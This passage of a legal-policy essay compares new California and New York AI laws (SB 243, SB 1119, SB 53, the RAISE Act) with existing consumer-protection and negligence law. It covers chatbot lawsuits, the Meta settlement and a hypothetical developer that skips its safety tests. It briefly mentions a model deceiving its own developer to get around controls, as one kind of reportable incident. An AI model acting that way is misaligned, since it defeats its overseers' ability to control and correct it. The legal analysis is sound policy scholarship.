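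Industry groups also wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer, as in Colorado. They warned that private suits would punish trivial mistakes, such as a glitch that delays a three-hour reminder, and said companies could get guidance from a single regulator. The Assembly Judiciary staff replied that SB 243 lets people sue only if they have suffered a concrete injury, so a late reminder that hurt nobody would not support a claim. This seems enough to answer the glitch example, but it does not fully answer the argument for a single regulator, since courts may still disagree about what a reasonable protocol is.

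### What existing law has done

Both families sued without relying on a chatbot statute. Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI's parent company, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her claims included product liability, negligence and a violation of Florida's consumer-protection act. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, including the consumer-protection claim, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

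Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court, also for product liability and negligence. They added a claim under the Unfair Competition Law and asked the court to order age verification and parental controls, much of what SB 1119 now requires. About a week after they sued, OpenAI announced that it would let parents link their accounts to their children's and receive alerts if a child was in acute distress. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 a year after Garcia's suit, but two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243.

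Padilla's argument that families need a right to sue is therefore weak when a child has died. SB 243 makes such cases easier, though, because a family can point to a specific duty instead of arguing over whether a chatbot is a "product" and what reasonable care would have been. His argument is stronger when a child suffers serious distress but no physical injury, because negligence law restricts suits for emotional harm alone.

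States have been slower to sue than the families. In January 2026, almost two years after Setzer's death, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI's parent company under the state's consumer-protection act and other laws. His office called it the first such suit by a state.

A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to 13 AI companies, calling sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns," a term for designs that impair people's ability to choose for themselves. The letter is probably the best evidence against Padilla's view of the law, because enforcers applied a consumer-protection idea to flattery, which need not involve any false claim about the product. If courts agree, existing law may already cover a good part of SB 1119. But in the letter the attorneys general could only ask for safety tests and independent audits, while SB 1119 requires risk assessments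 and audits.

The largest test so far involves social media. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 47 states. The states had begun investigating Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021, and dozens of them sued in October 2023. They relied on their consumer-protection acts and, in federal court, on the federal children's online privacy law. Bonta helped lead the federal suit and brought California's claims partly under the Unfair Competition Law.

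This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a regulatory void, because no legislature had to pass a new social-media statute first. A prosecutor would need about 3.4 million affected children to reach the same sum under SB 1119's penalty of $5,000 per child.

The case also shows some limits of the older law. In October 2024 the federal judge let the states' deception claims proceed, but held that Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what others post, blocked part of their unfairness claims over features such as infinite scroll. Those unfairness claims were the closest to Padilla's theory that a design can harm children without misleading them. Such claims might do better against a chatbot company, whose own system writes the messages.

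The Meta investigation took nearly five years to reach a settlement, by which time a girl who was 14 when it opened was an adult. New statutes are not obviously faster, since SB 243 took effect almost two years after Setzer died, while Garcia sued within eight months of his death. But once SB 1119's main duties start, a company will have to assess the risks to children before it releases a new chatbot. The Meta settlement does not put that duty on chatbot companies that were not party to it.

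## Scott Wiener and Alex Bores on disasters that have not happened yet

Wiener concedes more about existing law than the other sponsors do. In July 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the legislature, he told Vox that people could already sue a developer whose model harmed them (Piper, 2024). They would probably sue for negligence, the rule that anyone who fails to take reasonable care is liable for the resulting harm. He said this liability was much broader than his bill's, because under SB 1047 "only the Attorney General can sue, whereas under tort law anybody can sue."

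Wiener was trying to reassure developers when he said that liability was already broad, and he repeated the point the next month in a podcast, Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024). He argued that California still needed his bill because it would have made the largest developers test their models for catastrophic risks and reduce any significant risk they found. A negligence suit cannot do this in advance because the person suing has to show an injury, so if a developer skips its planned tests and nothing goes wrong, nobody has a claim.

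In February 2024, an interviewer for Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI* objected that companies were already limiting their models for fear of lawsuits. Wiener replied that "we don't exactly know what the companies are doing," that some took safety less seriously than others, and that "you need to have a standard."

Bores also distinguishes between preventing disasters and assigning liability afterward. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York Assembly debated in June 2025 applied to harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Assemblymember Jake Blumencranz asked about an AI system that brought down a plane with 87 passengers. Bores said the common law, or judge-made law, would already handle "after-the-fact liability." His bill was about which extreme cases developers had to plan for and test against.

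He does not think disasters are the only gap. He told the Assembly that bias and discrimination were real problems for other legislation, and he had sponsored a separate bill, the New York AI Consumer Protection Act, that resembled Colorado's 2024 act. In a November 2025 op-ed, Bores and Spence (2025), in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, argued more generally that unchecked AI creates "new risks that no one should have to shoulder." (Wayne Spence leads a union of state employees.)

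In these statements, both men compare their bills with negligence law and leave out consumer-protection acts. Unlike negligence law, those acts let an attorney general sue before anyone is hurt.

### From required tests to published plans

SB 1047's duties would have applied before anyone was hurt, but in August 2024, partly on the advice of the AI company Anthropic, Wiener gave up most penalties for violations that had not yet hurt anyone. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order a company to stop, and could have sought penalties if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

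Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), Wiener said that "SB 1047 was a liability law" and that, since it had failed, SB 53 was "a transparency law." Wiener's office described SB 53 as enacting the recommendations of a group of experts that Newsom had convened.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, put it into practice and comply with it, but does not specify which tests to run. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that a company with no safety policy could say so and accept the embarrassment. The enacted wording seems stricter than that, because a large developer must have a framework.

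In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025), but only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53.

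| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Main size test, besides computing power | Over $100 million to train | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | Over $100 million to train | Same as SB 53 |
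| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York kept some requirements of its own. Under the final text, published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must contribute to the new oversight office's costs and file a disclosure statement with it every two years, or pay $1,000 for each day the statement is late. The office can also write rules that require more reporting. The act has two tiers, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) explains that smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish basic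 facts about their models. But the section on the attorney general's penalties mentions only large developers.

The duty to report incidents is also only partly preventive. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in New York's final text require that harm has already occurred. The theft of a model, for example, does not count until someone has been hurt with it. The fourth kind requires no prior harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

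New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 added a preventive duty to the state's general law on deceptive practices, much as Colorado did with AI. Businesses that hold New Yorkers' private data must keep reasonable safeguards, and failure to comply counts as a violation of the older law. The attorney general can sue a business that lacks these safeguards even if no data has been stolen, but individuals cannot sue under the requirement.

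The RAISE Act also sets a minimum that the attorney general enforces. Labenz (2025), in *The RAISE Act*, introduced it as a "minimum standard," and MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* compared its incident reports to data-breach reports. But the RAISE Act mostly lets each developer write the standard it has to meet, whereas the SHIELD Act holds every business to a reasonableness standard that a court can apply.

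### A developer that skips its tests

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue says on its website that it tests every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer releases its next model without running the tests. The model has not hurt anyone when an engineer at the company tells California's attorney general about the skipped tests.

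Nobody can sue for negligence. A deception claim under the Unfair Competition Law has a reasonable chance, because the statement was false and the attorney general does not have to prove an injury. The company would argue that the statement was not material, since customers who pay $20 a month for help with their emails do not choose a model for its biological testing. But the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and a hospital or a bank might well care whether its supplier does what it says.

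This claim's weakness is that it depends on what the company said. If the website had promised to test "where appropriate," or had not mentioned testing, the attorney general would have to argue that customers assumed the tests took place.

An unfairness claim requires a likely injury, even if the company promised nothing. Suppose the untested model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so if the tests cost $1 million, the company should have run them. A court could accept all of this and still reject the claim because a 1 in 10,000 chance does not make the injury likely.

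The FTC argued in its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, that a practice can be unfair when the possible injury is large, even if the chance is low. In 2016 a federal appeals court doubted that reading of the law when it put the FTC's order on hold. In 2018 the same court threw out the order on different grounds, because the order required LabMD to have a reasonable security program without saying what that meant. An order to test AI models "reasonably" might fail for the same reason.

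California courts do not have to follow either ruling, and their tests for unfairness are looser. Still, the attorney general's claim would probably fail without strong evidence about what the model could do, and the company didn't collect any.

SB 53 makes the case much simpler. If the company's framework promises the tests, the attorney general only has to show that the company did not run them, not that customers cared or that a disaster was likely. The company also has to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases the model, so it must either leave a visible gap or invent a result, and either would be a further violation. SB 53 also gives the engineer more protection. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that existing whistleblower law protected only people who reported violations of the law, while SB 53 also protects people who report dangers even when no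 law has been broken.

A $1 million fine is only 0.05 percent of this company's revenue, and a few weeks' lead over a competitor could easily be worth more. That is the maximum for a first violation in the final version of New York's law. The maximum in the June version was $10 million, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025).

Companies can also write frameworks that promise little. The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act required a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The final act requires detail but omits that standard. It also gives a company 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. A developer could perhaps drop its biological tests, release the model the next day and explain the change a month later, although its summary of risk assessments would still be due at release.

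In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

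### Whether liability would do better

Wiener's concession gives his critics a good argument. A company that would face thousands of negligence suits after a disaster already has a strong reason to test its models, and it knows more about them than any legislator. The laws also largely duplicate what companies say they do. Wiener says his bills ask for tests that the labs had already promised, and Bores made a similar point about keeping promises in a post that O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* reproduces. New York's legislature acknowledges in its findings that the major developers publish safety frameworks voluntarily.

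In the Assembly debate, Bores repeatedly cited an opponent's estimate that complying with the RAISE Act would take one full-time employee. The estimate apparently came from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. This is a fair answer to complaints about cost, but if one more employee is enough, the act is probably not causing much new testing. It would mainly stop companies from quietly dropping the tests they already run, which could matter a good deal when they are racing each other.

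Some lawyers who worry about AI disasters would rather strengthen liability than have legislators list precautions. A company that has to pay for any harm will look for precautions the legislators didn't think of. Gabriel Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law and AI, has proposed holding developers liable even when they took reasonable care, with extra damages when a smaller accident shows that the company had risked a much larger one.

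Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has pointed out that liability deters only companies that know they can be held liable. The debate over SB 1047 suggests that some did not know. Piper told Wiener she had seen people object that the bill would be like making engine manufacturers liable for car accidents. Wiener replied that manufacturers can already be liable if a negligent design contributed to the crash. He added that some opponents insisted they could not possibly be liable for a catastrophe.

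Even a well-informed company cannot lose more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion contributes to a disaster that costs $500 billion, its owners lose at most $50 billion, and the victims recover a tenth of their losses. So the owners have no more financial reason to prevent that disaster than one a tenth of its size. If a criminal used the developer's model along with a textbook and another company's model, victims would also have trouble proving that the developer's model made the difference. Weil's extra damages are meant to deal with the first problem, but they would require legislators or judges to change the law, so his proposal doesn't support the view that existing law is enough.

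Penalties of $1 million cannot replace the threat of a $50 billion judgment either, and the new laws are not meant to replace it. New York's act says its duties are in addition to those under other laws. After a disaster, victims could use a company's framework as evidence of what the company had thought reasonable. This might tempt companies to promise less, but they cannot drop the framework.

The new laws are more open to a free-speech challenge than consumer-protection acts are, because they compel companies to publish things. Rozenshtein raised this with Wiener. Courts are lenient toward laws that require companies to state uncontroversial facts, but that leniency may not extend to requiring a company's opinion of whether its own model might cause a catastrophe. Wiener compared the disclosures to the financial filings companies make for investors. The comparison is reasonable, but a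 ban on false advertising is easier to defend because misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection.

### If Congress overrides state AI laws

Both sponsors say they would prefer a good federal law. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that he feared a "watered-down" one that would also override state laws. In February 2026 he said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By May he was running for Congress, and his campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) said Congress had done "absolutely nothing" to govern AI.

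In December 2025, President Trump signed the order that Wiener called outrageous. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado the following April. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but this one also directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt many state AI laws while sparing those on child safety. Padilla's chatbot laws might survive such a law, but Wiener's and Bores's probably would not.

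In June 2025 Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year pause on AI laws in states that accepted certain federal broadband money. It would have left general laws in force, including those on unfair or deceptive practices, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the pause.

If Congress passed something similar, states would be left mostly with consumer-protection acts, negligence law and discrimination law. The attorney general in the example would have to go back to the deception claim, which could still work while the company's old promises remained on its website. But no state could require the company to keep publishing those promises, and its lawyers might well advise it to take them down.
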